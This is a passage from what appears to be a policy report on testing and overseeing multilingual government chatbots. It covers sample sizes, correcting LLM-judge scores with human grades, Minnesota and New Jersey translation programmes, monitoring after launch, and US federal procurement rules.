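Two evaluators should grade at least 50 of the same answers without consulting each other. If their agreement, measured by kappa, is low, the cause is often an unclear answer key. For example, one evaluator may think a missing deadline makes an answer wrong, while the other thinks it only makes the answer incomplete. After discussing such cases, they can rewrite the key and grade a new batch. The three doctors who labelled the Chinese translations for Mehandru's team also graded alone first, then met to settle their differences.

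The agency should keep each evaluator's original grade even after the evaluators agree on a final one. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found, in tests on software tasks, that merging the grades of people who disagree often makes a model judge appear to match or beat human graders. The agency can avoid this by comparing the judge with human graders separately on the answers where the graders agreed and the answers where they didn't. If two native speakers honestly differ about what an answer means, users probably will too, and it is best to rewrite the answer.

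### How many answers to grade

If a chatbot makes severe errors at a rate p, the chance that n randomly chosen answers contain none is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A clean result is hard to explain by luck if that chance is below 5%. Setting it to exactly 5% and solving for p gives, when p is small,

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If evaluators find no severe errors in 300 answers, the agency can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. A single severe error would raise that limit to about 1.6%. With no severe errors in 50 answers, the limit is about 6%. By the same calculation, MATRI's perfect record on 45 English emergencies is still compatible with missing about one in 16.

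This holds only if the 300 questions are a random sample of what people ask and the evaluators notice every severe error. If they miss one in five, their 300 answers count as only 240, and the limit rises from 1% to 1.25%. Even a 1% rate may be too high, since a chatbot that gives 10,000 answers a month would make 100 severe errors in that time.

Comparing two languages takes a different calculation. The number of answers needed in each is roughly

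n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 keeps the chance of reporting a gap that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting one that does. To tell 90% accuracy from 80%, the agency needs

7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 196

or about 200 answers in each language. To tell 90% from 85%, it needs about 680, because halving the gap makes it much harder to distinguish from chance.

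Using matched questions in both languages reduces the number needed. The agency can replace the term in square brackets in the formula with the share of questions that the chatbot gets right in only one language. If it gets 12% right only in English and 2% right only in Khmer, the share is 14%, and about 110 matched questions are enough to detect the same ten-point gap. Asking each question several times helps spot unstable answers, but 40 questions asked five times each are much weaker evidence than 200 different questions.

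### Correcting a model judge with a few human grades

If an agency uses a model judge to grade 2,000 Khmer answers, the judge's pass rate will usually differ from the chatbot's true accuracy, and the size of the error depends on how accurate the chatbot is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that passes 90% of correct answers and fails 70% of wrong ones. If the chatbot's true accuracy were 90% in English and 60% in Khmer, this judge would pass 84% of the English answers and 66% of the Khmer ones. The 30-point gap would look like 18 points, even if the judge were equally good in both languages.

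A small set of human grades can correct the error. Suppose the judge passes 92% of the 2,000 answers. Khmer speakers then grade a random 100 of them, and their verdicts compare with the judge's as follows.

| | People accept | People reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passed | 82 | 10 | 92 |
| Judge failed | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

On these 100 answers the judge passed 92% and people accepted 84%, so the judge was too generous by eight points. Taking eight points off its rate for all 2,000 gives the corrected estimate:

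0.92 − (0.92 − 0.84) = 0.84

or 84%. The uncertainty has two sources. The judge's rate comes from a sample of 2,000, which contributes a variance (a measure of random error) of

0.92 × 0.08 ÷ 2,000 ≈ 0.00004

The eight-point correction comes from only 100 answers. Judge and people differed on 12 of them, so it contributes

(0.12 − 0.08²) ÷ 100 ≈ 0.00114

The square root of the total is about 0.034. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 6.7 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 77% to 91%.

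The 100 human grades alone also give 84%, with a margin of 7.2 points. Grading 2,000 answers by machine narrowed that margin by half a point, about as much as grading 15 more by hand would have. Running the judge on 200,000 answers would hardly narrow it further, because almost all of the uncertainty comes from having only 100 human grades.

Lee and colleagues recommend another correction, based on how often the judge is right about each kind of answer. Here it passes 82 of the 84 correct answers (97.6%) and fails six of the 16 wrong ones (37.5%). The estimate is

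(0.92 + 0.375 − 1) ÷ (0.976 + 0.375 − 1) ≈ 0.84

which is again 84%, but the interval is now roughly 70% to 98%. The 37.5% rests on just 16 answers, and dividing by 0.351 nearly triples the effect of any error in it. The method has a purpose, though. It still works when the human-graded set has a different share of wrong answers from the set under test, for instance because the agency deliberately included many bad ones. Simple subtraction would then give a biased result.

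The agency should have people grade answers in each language. It should not use a correction for the LLM judge's errors in English to adjust its Khmer scores, because the judge may be strict in one language and lenient in the other. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a judge's reliability can also vary between the models it grades, so reusing a correction after the chatbot changes is risky. It adds that corrected estimates and their intervals can become unstable when there are few human grades, as is usual in a language with few evaluators.

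### Why a weak judge saves so little

In the example, people accept 84% of all answers and 89% of those that the judge passes, so a pass should make the agency only slightly more confident in an answer. The judge agrees with people 88% of the time, but mostly by passing correct answers, and it also passes ten of the 16 wrong ones.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved how much any unbiased correction of this kind can save. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's, each human grade is worth at most

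1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

grades without a judge, however many answers the judge goes through. For the table above, ρ² is about 0.23, so the 100 human grades are worth at most about 129. Simple subtraction gets only about half of that benefit, and the rest requires giving the judge's scores less weight. With a correlation of 0.13, as in the Indian study, 100 grades would be worth about 102.

A better judge would save much more. If it caught 14 of the 16 wrong answers and failed two correct ones, 100 human grades could be worth up to about 360. But Dorner and colleagues also proved that when the judge is no more accurate than the system it grades, the multiplier can't exceed two. In their experiments, the multiplier rarely exceeded two, except when a leading model judged a much weaker one. An agency that uses a current model for its chatbot will seldom have a much better one to judge it.

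Lee and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with newer judges. They tested seven on a large set of human preferences between chatbots' answers. For all seven, using the human grades to correct the judge gave a less precise result than using the human grades alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among those closest to matching it. On an easier test, correcting GPT-4.1 mini already gave a more precise result than human grades alone. Dorner's limit of two also assumes that judging an answer is about as hard as writing one. An answer key makes judging easier because the judge only has to look for listed facts. A judge with a good key might therefore save a useful amount of work even in Khmer.

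A judge too weak to measure accuracy can still help evaluators find errors to fix. In the example, it marked 160 of the 2,000 answers as wrong. If the sample of 100 is typical, about 120 of those 160 are really wrong, so a Khmer speaker who reads them will find a mistake in three out of four, compared with one in six if she reads answers at random. Hamna and colleagues suggest a similar division of work, with models sorting the answers and people checking the important ones. But about 200 of the 1,840 answers that the judge passed are also wrong. An agency with 40 hours of a Khmer speaker's time should therefore have her grade a random sample first, to measure the chatbot's accuracy, and then spend the remaining hours on the answers that the judge marked as wrong.

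## Human review, hand-off and monitoring after launch

A chatbot answers within seconds, so nobody can check each answer before the user reads it. An agency can instead have staff approve the text the chatbot draws on, take over conversations it should not handle, and read some of its answers afterwards. How much of this is practical depends on the language, since a state may employ dozens of Spanish speakers but only one or two people who can translate into Hmong.

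| Method | When a person checks | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of approved answers | Before launch and after every change | Translators' time for each answer in each language | No answer to unexpected questions |
| Search of human-translated pages | Before publication | Keeping translations up to date | Nobody has checked the chatbot's summary |
| Limits on topics | When staff choose the topics | Less help with the questions that matter most | The chatbot must recognise the topic in every language |
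| Warnings | Only if the user asks someone | Almost nothing | Users often can't judge the answer |
| Hand-off to a person who speaks the language or has an interpreter | During the conversation | Staff and interpreters | Waiting times and closed offices |

### Approving answers in advance

Minnesota's Driver and Vehicle Services launched an assistant in English, Spanish, Somali and Hmong in March 2023. The agency first rewrote 499 documents in plain English, according to Minnesota IT Services' *Revamping Access* (2023). Software translated the assistant's answers to common questions, certified translators reviewed the translations, and local speakers of each language reviewed them again. People have written Hmong for only about 60 years, and it has no exact equivalent for many official terms. The Hmong for "vehicle registration", *npe tsheb*, means "car name". For some terms, the team had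 to spell the English word phonetically or explain the idea.

Government Technology's *Can AI-Powered Virtual Assistants Crack the Language Barrier?* reports that the assistant had no matching response for 6% of what people typed between March and December 2023. Spanish and Hmong made up a slightly larger share of these failures than of conversations. The 6% does not include wrong matches. If the assistant matches a Hmong speaker's question about renewing a licence to the approved answer on renewing number-plate stickers, the user gets a well-written answer on the wrong subject. The state does not appear to have published how often the matches were right.

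A chatbot that searches human-translated pages covers more questions, and the translations also help people who never use the chatbot. The Limited English Proficiency Committee's *Improving Access to Public Websites and Digital Services* (2021), a guide from a committee of US agencies, recommends that a human translator proofread all vital machine-translated content before an agency posts it. The guide adds that search engines can't find text that software translates only when someone opens the page. For a health programme, this proofreading may also meet the legal duty of human review.

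The main continuing cost is updating the translations. Staff at Minnesota's human services department need new translations for one of their websites four to 12 times a year, depending on the material. When an English page changes, the chatbot should stop using the old translation until someone has corrected it. Nobody seems to have published a trial comparing chatbots that search human-translated pages with chatbots that translate as they go, so the case for using human-translated pages depends on evidence about the translations themselves.

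### Minnesota's translation office

Minnesota law requires a central office to translate written material for state agencies and maintain web pages in Spanish, Hmong and Somali (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes). Agencies upload a document, ChatGPT drafts a translation, and the office's six multilingual staff check and correct it. In its 2024 trial period, the office handled more than 230 requests and replied within 48 hours, whereas outside contractors had taken weeks, according to Minnesota IT Services' *Voice for All* (2024).

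Officials from the human services department described the results at a conference in May 2026. Route Fifty's *4 questions to ask before turning to AI for translation services* (2026) reports that translating material into Spanish or Somali now takes about one hour instead of two, and translating into Hmong takes two hours instead of four. One official called quality assurance "probably the most important step" and said that agencies now ask for fewer revisions. These accounts come from satisfied customers and do not measure accuracy.

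Many of the other figures come from OpenAI, which sells ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Six linguists, twenty-five agencies, one translation engine* (2026) reports that each month the office handles 400 to 600 requests and saves the state $120,000 to $140,000. Adam Taha, then the office's director, based the savings estimate on what outside vendors would have charged. OpenAI does not mention subtracting the salaries of the six staff.

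Taha also ran a blind comparison in which native speakers preferred ChatGPT's Spanish to human translations. OpenAI does not say how many raters or texts were involved, and translation software was already closer to professional quality in Spanish than in Somali. Taha estimates that the accuracy of the Somali drafts has risen from about 90% to 94% or 95% because staff feed their corrections back to the system every week. OpenAI does not define accuracy, but if it means the share of correct sentences, a 20-sentence notice would still contain about one wrong sentence before anyone corrected it.

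Another vendor page, OpenAI's *Minnesota’s Enterprise Translation Office uses ChatGPT to bridge language gaps*, claims that this feedback ensures "no mistakes or discrepancies occur twice". That is implausible, because a model can fail to apply an entry in its glossary, or apply it where the word means something else.

The reported workload is believable. The same page reports about 2 million words across 3,000 requests, or about 670 words each. At 500 requests a month, each of the six staff would handle about four a day. If each request takes one or two hours, that is half to all of a working day, so the staff have enough time to check properly but little to spare.

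The office's pace also gives an estimate of the cost of a bank of approved answers. Two hundred answers of 100 words each come to 20,000 words, or about 30 documents of the usual length. These would take 30 hours in Spanish and 60 in Hmong. At $50 an hour, the agency would pay $1,500 for Spanish and $3,000 for Hmong.

Outside research supports having translators correct machine drafts, at least in Spanish. In *Machine translation for language access in government settings*, 27 professional translators worked on official legal documents. Correcting a draft was much faster than translating from scratch, and the quality was similar. Correcting may save less time in languages where the drafts are poor, as it did in the hospital study that included Armenian.

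All of this works only for text that can wait a few hours. The office has also helped another agency try ChatGPT's voice feature for live interpreting, where no linguist can correct a sentence before the listener hears it.

### New Jersey's toolkit

New Jersey's labour department and U.S. Digital Response, a non-profit that provides technical volunteers to governments, wrote *AI translation assistants for unemployment insurance benefits* (2024). It shows employees how to translate official text without programming skills. An employee gives ChatGPT or a similar tool a glossary and a translation guide, and uses ready-made instructions to turn the text into plain English, then Spanish. A native speaker edits the result, workers who might claim benefits test it, and the agency stores the final version for reuse.

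The toolkit's example shows why the editing matters. The plain English version says that people fired for misconduct "might be disqualified from collecting unemployment benefits for a while". The AI's Spanish version said only *beneficios* ("benefits"), which could make a reader fear losing her food aid, and the editor restored *beneficios de desempleo* ("unemployment benefits"). The editor also removed *despido justificado* ("justified dismissal"), which the AI had offered as another term for being fired. A worker fired for being slow may still qualify for benefits, and she should not have to describe her dismissal as justified. The edited version still uses *con causa* ("for cause"), which some readers may take to mean misconduct.

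U.S. Digital Response reports that the AI made the work three times faster and that its translations scored above 90% for accuracy. Eleven Spanish speakers from six countries found very little difference between the AI's translations and those of experts. That is encouraging, but if a phrase misleads one reader in five, there is about a 9% chance that none of 11 readers will be misled by it. The toolkit also mentions much shorter application times, but those followed a redesign of the form in English and Spanish, and the AI project was an addition to that work.

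Some of the toolkit's advice is risky. For agencies with no bilingual staff, the toolkit suggests having the AI produce alternative versions and scoring them with a rubric. Elsewhere, it suggests asking the AI to score its own translation. Models used as judges tend to give scores that are too high, as in the Indian health study, so paying a translator for a day would be safer.

### Limits, warnings and hand-off

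An agency can restrict a chatbot to questions where a mistake does little damage, as the District of Columbia recommends for translation devices. The limits can differ by language. For example, the chatbot might explain eligibility in Spanish but give only opening hours and lists of documents in Somali. Some tasks are safe in almost any language. Minnesota's assistant can look up whether someone's number plates are ready, which takes only a few fixed phrases.

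Topic limits are easy to set up, but they turn away the people with the most important questions. The chatbot also has to recognise a restricted topic however it is phrased. For example, "Will they stop my card?" is a question about food aid that mentions neither the programme nor its rules. The evidence for limits is indirect. Translation studies show where machines make serious errors, but nobody seems to have measured how much harm the limits prevent.

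Warnings cost even less, but the evidence for them is mixed. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) showed 52 people short passages of advice with a disclaimer at the top, at the end, or in bold at the end, or with no disclaimer. Placement made no significant difference to how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them. Some took a warning about AI as a sign of honesty, which made them more trusting. The measure is doubtful, however, because people who saw no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, almost the same as the 3.26 from people who saw one at the top.

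*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) found more support for warnings. On questions from a law-school admission test, a fixed disclaimer was the only measure that significantly helped people both to accept a language model's good advice and to reject its bad advice. No measure reliably did so on the study's other task. A woman asking whether her brother's wages count towards her food-aid application usually can't compare the advice with her own reasoning, as someone working through a logic question can.

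People can misjudge a translation even when they have extra information about it. In *Should I Share this Translation?*, English speakers who had the most useful aid, a table of questions and answers, still misjudged about a quarter of the Spanish translations. They were also worse at spotting bad translations than at recognising good ones. A general warning that an answer "may contain errors" gives a reader less information than that table did. It would be more useful to tell citizens, in their own language, to call a particular number before they send a form.

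When a chatbot gives a citizen a phone number, the person who answers must be someone she can understand. The Limited English Proficiency Committee advises agencies to make sure that phone lines and chats listed on a translated page reply in the same language. Otherwise, a label should say that the reply will be in English and explain how to get help. Minnesota's assistant gives contact details when it cannot answer, according to the Minnesota Department of Public Safety's *Department of Public Safety launches multilingual virtual assistant* (2023). Contact details are only part of a hand-off, because the caller may still have to get through an English menu and explain everything again. A complete hand-off connects her to an interpreter or bilingual officer and passes on her messages as she wrote them.

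Hand-off has the best evidence of these methods because trained interpreters make far fewer errors than software or untrained relatives. It can also be inexpensive. Minnesota's assistant had 87,813 conversations from March to December 2023. Almost 91% were in English, nearly 8% in Spanish, 1% in Somali and less than 0.5% in Hmong. If an interpreter costs $1 a minute and a call lasts 15 minutes, passing 6% of the 7,000 or so Spanish conversations to an interpreter would have cost about $6,300. Passing on every Hmong conversation, fewer than 440 in all, would have cost at most $6,600 and taken up to 110 hours of an officer's time. More people might ask for help if they knew a person would answer, but an agency can often afford to have someone handle every difficult question in a rarely used language.

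### Why complaints are not enough

Monitoring starts with a log that records the language of each question and answer, the source page, the model version, and whether a hand-off reached anyone. Even simple counts can surprise the people in charge. According to Route Fifty's *How generative AI is being used to put the humanity back* (2023), Pong Xiong, the director of Driver and Vehicle Services, said that the assistant had held about 150,000 conversations by August 2023, most of them not in English. Later records show far fewer conversations, nine-tenths of them in English, and an official count in May 2023 had already put English at 96%. The agency may have been counting different things at different times, but that would hardly explain Xiong's claim about languages.

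Counting conversations by language can also reveal that people are staying away. Minnesota has about three times as many Spanish speakers as Hmong speakers, but the assistant had at least 15 times as many conversations in Spanish as in Hmong. Many Hmong speakers may prefer to read English. Others may never have found the assistant, or may have tried it once and given up. The agency can't tell from the log which explanation is right, so it has to ask Hmong community groups.

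An agency that waits for complaints will learn very little about such a language. Suppose 5% of the Hmong conversations contained a severe error and 2% of the people affected complained. Taking the highest possible number of Hmong conversations gives

87,813 × 0.005 ≈ 439 conversations

439 × 0.05 ≈ 22 severe errors

22 × 0.02 ≈ 0.44 complaints

The agency should expect less than one complaint in ten months. If complaints arrive independently, there is a 64% chance that it receives none in that time.

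The 2% figure is invented and probably too high. By the time Xiong spoke, users had sent almost 1,650 comments through the assistant's feedback tool. That is 1.1% of the conversations he cited, or 1.9% of the total given in the later records. Most of the comments were about problems that users could easily see, such as trouble logging in and contradictory information on the website.

A phone line in Washington State shows how long a fault can last when an agency relies on complaints. Callers to the Department of Licensing who chose Spanish heard an automated voice speaking English with a Spanish accent. Maya Edwards posted a video of it on TikTok in July 2025, but few people watched. In February 2026 she called again, found the same fault and reposted the video (Carrillo-Casas, 2026, *Washington state couple seeks licensing help in Spanish*). The repost drew around 2 million views, and the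 agency apologised and announced a fix within days (Attanasio, 2026, *Washington roasted for using AI feature with heavily accented English*). Edwards's husband, who had made the first call with her, is bilingual, but a caller who spoke only Spanish might not have known what had gone wrong or how to complain in English.

Reporters confirmed the fault by phoning the line. The agency's staff could have found it just as easily by making a test call in each language after every change. A chatbot needs the same routine. Staff could test it with perhaps 20 fixed questions in each language whenever they change the model, its instructions or the documents it searches. Once translators have written the expected answers, each repeat takes little of their time.

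Fixed questions won't catch mistakes on subjects that nobody thought to include, so someone also has to read real conversations. A random 1% sample of Minnesota's conversations would contain about 880, but only four would be in Hmong. If 5% of Hmong conversations contained a severe error, those four would have an 81% chance of containing none. Reading every Hmong conversation, about ten a week, would be better. At five minutes each, this would take 37 hours over the ten months. At that error rate, the reader would have a 95% chance of finding a severe error within six weeks.

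A random sample is enough to estimate the error rate in Spanish, which has about 7,000 conversations. Reviewers can also look for errors in conversations where the user repeated a question, switched to English or left suddenly. The agency should leave these additional conversations out of its estimate because they are likely to be worse than average. Conversations may mention someone's immigration status or a violent husband, so reviewers should see them only after staff have removed names and other personal details.

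The agency should decide before launch what would make it withdraw a language. One possible rule is to switch off generated answers in that language if reviewers find two severe errors in any 60 consecutive conversations. In a given set of 60, a chatbot with a 5% rate of severe errors would trigger the rule about 81% of the time, and one with a 1% rate about 12% of the time. The agency should withdraw an individual answer at once if it contains even one error that could affect many people, such as a wrong deadline.

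A Washington state agency took all foreign-language options off its phone line while it dealt with an AI voice that spoke English with a Spanish accent, according to StateScoop's *Washington state agency removes AI with Spanish-accented English from phone system*. The agency's own staff had caused the fault with a change they made while adding nine languages. Taking down a faulty recording is sensible, but callers still need a number where they can reach an interpreter.

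### Whether to withhold an imperfect service

Officials and researchers disagree about whether an agency should offer a language before it can support that language well. US government web guidance from 2012, *Automated Translation*, argues against publishing poor translations with a disclaimer, because a disclaimer "works for the agency, but it does not work for the person" who needs the information. An agency with little money should translate the most important tasks properly and add others later.

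A more recent viewpoint, *Ethical Risks and Structural Implications of AI-Mediated Medical Interpreting*, accepts that software may sometimes be better than no interpreter, but objects that hospitals may come to see it as an acceptable replacement for qualified interpreters. A benefits office could make the same mistake by adding a Somali-language chatbot one year and cutting its interpreting budget the next.

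People on the other side see what happens when no help is available. In *Caregiver and Pediatric Clinician Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence for Language Services*, a pediatrician said even common instructions don't exist in less common languages. An emergency doctor said translated consent forms had to be instant because an hour was too long to wait. Xiong, who is Hmong, translated for his parents as a child and wanted people like them to be able to deal with the state by themselves. Before the assistant was introduced, customers who spoke no English could use a phone line with translation or bring a relative, according to Government Technology's *Translation AI Helps Bridge Language Barrier for Minnesota DVS*.

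Much depends on what people would do without the chatbot. Suppose 30 out of 100 Somali speakers would reach an interpreter, and 95% of them would end up with the right answer. The other 70 would guess or ask a relative, and 40% of them would be right. Without a chatbot, the share with the right answer is

0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.40 ≈ 57%

If everyone used the chatbot instead, it would have to be right more than 57% of the time to leave the group better off. If 80 of the 100 could reach an interpreter, that threshold would rise to 84%. The case for withholding a weak chatbot is therefore strongest where the existing service is good. Treating the chatbot as a replacement for interpreters is also dangerous, because cutting them makes the chatbot look better by comparison without improving it. The threshold should be higher still where a wrong answer would stop someone from looking for help.

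An agency can often withhold generated answers in a language and still serve people in that language. In Spanish, where Martos and colleagues found machine translation close to professional quality, the agency could allow generated answers and review a sample. In Somali, where they found a serious error in nearly every section, it could offer approved answers and an interpreter. The hardest cases are urgent messages in languages for which no translator is available. During a flood at night, a short machine-translated warning to move to higher ground may be worth sending even if its grammar is poor, while a notice about someone's benefits can usually wait until a translator is available.

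## What agencies require of vendors before buying

None of the main rules on how governments buy and use AI requires an agency to test a chatbot separately in each language it offers. US federal policy comes closest, because it calls for testing with data that resembles what real users will type. But in most places the strictest rules apply to systems that make or shape official decisions, and usually don't cover chatbots that only give information. An agency that wants evidence that its chatbot works in Hmong, for example, has to write the test into the contract.

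### When a federal chatbot counts as high-impact

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management policy for US federal agencies, issued two memos on AI on April 3, 2025. The first, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, is usually called M-25-21. It keeps its strict requirements for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. OMB lists 15 kinds of use that it presumes to be high-impact, and two of them could cover a benefits chatbot:

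- people's ability to apply for critical federal services and benefits, and decisions on their requests;
- translation that is legally binding, or that belongs to an interaction that directly informs an agency's decision or action.

America.gov in its present form probably fits neither. If it wrongly tells a woman that her brother's wages count towards her food-aid application, she may decide not to apply, but OMB's list concerns AI that is a principal basis for an agency's decision. A lawyer could argue the opposite, since the general definition covers effects on access to critical government services and does not specify whose decision it means. The presumption should apply once people can complete applications on the site, which the government plans for 2027. It should also apply if software translates a Spanish speaker's answers for the official who decides her case.

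Some agencies already classify conversational tools as high-impact, the strict category. Government Executive (2026) counts 445 high-impact uses in the 2025 federal inventory. Veterans Affairs reported 215 of them, including a voicebot for its call centres.

An agency must test a high-impact system before launch. If it has no access to the underlying model, it can query the service and study the answers, or give the vendor test data and collect the results. The agency must also write an impact assessment that compares the system with the existing process, explains whether the data suit the purpose, and considers effects on civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk. After launch, the agency must monitor the system and, where appropriate, give people affected by its decisions a way to appeal.

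These requirements do not mention testing by language. An agency could test only in English and still claim to comply. But OMB wants the testing to reflect "expected real-world outcomes", which include outcomes for any Spanish speakers who use the service.

### Waivers, pilots and reclassification

Agencies had until April 2026 to document these practices for their high-impact systems, and they must safely stop using any system that does not meet the requirements. Parts of the Justice Department had not finished their assessments when the department reported its 2025 AI uses, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*.

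An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a specific system after finding in writing that meeting it would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer has to recertify the waiver each year, and the agency has to publish a summary of it. Pilots are exempt if they are small and short, the officer certifies them, and people can opt in or out where possible. An agency could run a Vietnamese chatbot as a pilot, but an opt-out notice in English would give no real choice to users who can't read it.

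An official can also declare that a use on OMB's list is not high-impact. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) counts 110 such declarations, in addition to the 445 high-impact uses. FedScoop reports that the Department of Homeland Security appears to use these declarations heavily.

That department had earlier decided that a translation tool for Immigration and Customs Enforcement did not affect people's rights, partly because staff would not rely on it alone for material vital to someone's rights or benefits. Just Security objected that agents would probably use it to explain rights and deadlines to migrants. FedScoop later found the tool listed as in use since June 2025. OMB's current wording should make the department's reasoning harder to defend, since what a migrant says through the tool may directly inform what an officer does next.

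The high-impact category was still in use in August 2026, when the government's personnel office advised that several uses of AI in hiring probably fall outside it, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* found from agencies' compliance plans that they differ widely in how they handle high-impact uses. Two agencies could therefore classify nearly identical chatbots differently.

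### What federal buyers have to test

The second memo, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, is more useful for chatbots because its testing rules apply whether or not a system is labeled high-impact. When an agency compares bids, it must test the products as far as practicable. The contract must let the agency re-evaluate the system regularly, for example every quarter.

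For its own evaluations, the agency must use test data it has defined. The data should be unavailable to the vendor and as similar as possible to what the system handles in real use. If a tenth of the questions will be in Spanish, an English-only test set does not meet that standard. This is the closest federal policy comes to requiring a test in each language. It leaves a gap for rare languages, because a test set that mirrors real use would have only one or two Hmong questions in 300.

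OMB also encourages, but does not require, agencies to make vendors meet performance standards before releasing a new version and restore the old version if the new one falls short.

In December 2025, OMB issued a third memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04. It supplements the April memos, and a May 2026 purchasing letter from the Department of Energy, *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), still treats all three as current policy. M-26-04 carries out an executive order against "woke" AI and requires that any language models agencies buy be truthful and politically neutral. It also lists further information that agencies may request from vendors, such as bias test results, and states that benchmarks comparing performance across languages will be necessary "in some instances".

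OMB does not specify those instances. A benefits agency could reasonably argue that its chatbot qualifies, since a model that gives the right rule in English and the wrong one in Hmong is not truthful to everyone who asks. But a vendor's benchmark measures the model in general, so it cannot show whether a chatbot built on that model finds the right page about food aid. M-26-04 lapses in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

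The memos bind only federal agencies. A state office that buys a SNAP chatbot follows its state's purchasing rules, even though the benefits are federal.

### Contract terms now in use

No public contract for a multilingual government chatbot appears to set an accuracy threshold for each language, or a remedy if the chatbot fails in one of them. The most detailed terms available are in a standard clause that the General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's central buyer, put into effect on October 19, 2026. The clause expressly covers chatbots, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

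Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the clause lets the government run automated assessments of a model's truthfulness, safety and other qualities, and suspend use of the model at any time. The vendor has seven days to report a material change that makes the model less accurate or weakens its safeguards, and 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause. The clause also overrides conflicting terms of service, which matters because commercial terms often let the vendor change the product at will and disclaim responsibility for the product's output.

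Neither Will nor Wiley mentions any provision on languages. Each of these powers is weaker for languages that few people use. If a new model gets worse only in Hmong, the vendor may not notice, or may not consider the change material. Even a prompt report can come too late. At the rate people used Minnesota's licensing assistant in 2023, a seven-day delay would cover about 160 conversations in Spanish and ten in Hmong. The power to suspend applies to the model, so an agency needs a separate term to stop only the Hmong answers.

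If the government ends an order because of the vendor's failings, the vendor is liable for decommissioning costs only up to 25% of the order's value, or $50,000 on a $200,000 order. The June draft also required the government to give the vendor written notice and a chance to fix the problem first, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

It is less clear how secret the government's tests can be. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* explains that the June draft allowed unannounced assessments against benchmarks the vendor had not seen. The final clause keeps the assessments, and M-25-22 separately directs agencies to keep their test data private.

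### California, Canada, Britain and the European Union

Other governments draw much the same line between systems that help decide a person's case and systems that only inform.

| Rules | Uses that attract the strictest duties | Duties for a chatbot that only informs | Testing in each language |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal memos | AI that is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects | Testing of bids and regular re-evaluation | Comparisons "in some instances" |
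| California's 2024 law on generative AI and its purchasing guidelines | Uses that the state's risk assessment rates as higher-risk | A notice that AI wrote the answer, and a way to reach an employee | Not required |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Systems that make or support administrative decisions about clients | Generally none | Not required |
| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | No strict category | A public record of how the tool works | Not required |
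| EU AI Act | Systems that public bodies use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits | A notice that the user is dealing with AI | Not required by name |

California's notice helps only people who can read it and can talk to the employee it refers them to. Canada's directive requires departments to score each decision system for its possible effects on people's rights, health and finances. Systems with higher scores need outside review, and at the top two of four levels a human must make the final decision. A chatbot that explains pension rules makes no such decision, so the duty to serve French and English speakers equally well comes from Canada's language law rather than its AI directive.

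Britain's standard covers chatbots because it applies to tools that deal directly with the public as well as those that influence decisions. It requires departments to publish information about these tools but doesn't set a level of performance they must meet. GOV.UK Chat's record doesn't mention Welsh, which shows how little a department has to disclose about languages. The government's AI Playbook, published in 2025, advises departments to test AI before and after launch but sets no pass mark for any language.

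In the EU, a chatbot that assesses whether someone qualifies for housing aid could count as high-risk. Its provider would then have to declare its accuracy and use data suited to the place and setting where people will use it. A Finnish agency could read that as a reason to test in Swedish, Finland's other national language. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, by as much as 16 months for systems of this kind.

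There is some logic to distinguishing between deciding and informing, but it leaves the weakest safeguards for mistakes that nobody will review. When an official makes a wrong decision, the person gets a letter and can appeal, but someone who does not apply because of a chatbot's mistake gets no letter and has no decision to appeal.

### An acceptance test in Spanish and Hmong

In an acceptance test, the buyer checks a product against agreed limits before paying for it. BIG Language's *AI in Government Language Access Programs* (2026) recommends testing each language separately when a chatbot answers common questions, and leaving eligibility decisions to human translators. BIG Language sells translation, so it has an interest in recommending human translators. Many questions also don't fit neatly into either category. For example, people commonly ask whether a brother's wages count, and the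 answer can determine whether they apply.

Suppose a state is buying a retrieval-grounded chatbot for food aid that will write its own answers in English, Spanish and Hmong. The contract could set out the following test. The limits and costs are illustrative, and an agency should adjust them to the harm its own errors could do.

The agency draws 300 everyday questions at random from call-centre notes, counter staff and community groups, and has bilingual people write matched versions in all three languages. Some questions should be written first in Hmong. The set should keep typing errors that change a word's meaning, which can happen easily in Hmong because the last letter of a syllable marks its tone. It should also cover White Hmong and Green Hmong, the two main varieties spoken in the United States.

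Another 60 questions test particular risks. Twenty involve a user in danger, 20 are harmless but contain alarming words such as "drug conviction", and 20 have no answer in the official guidance.

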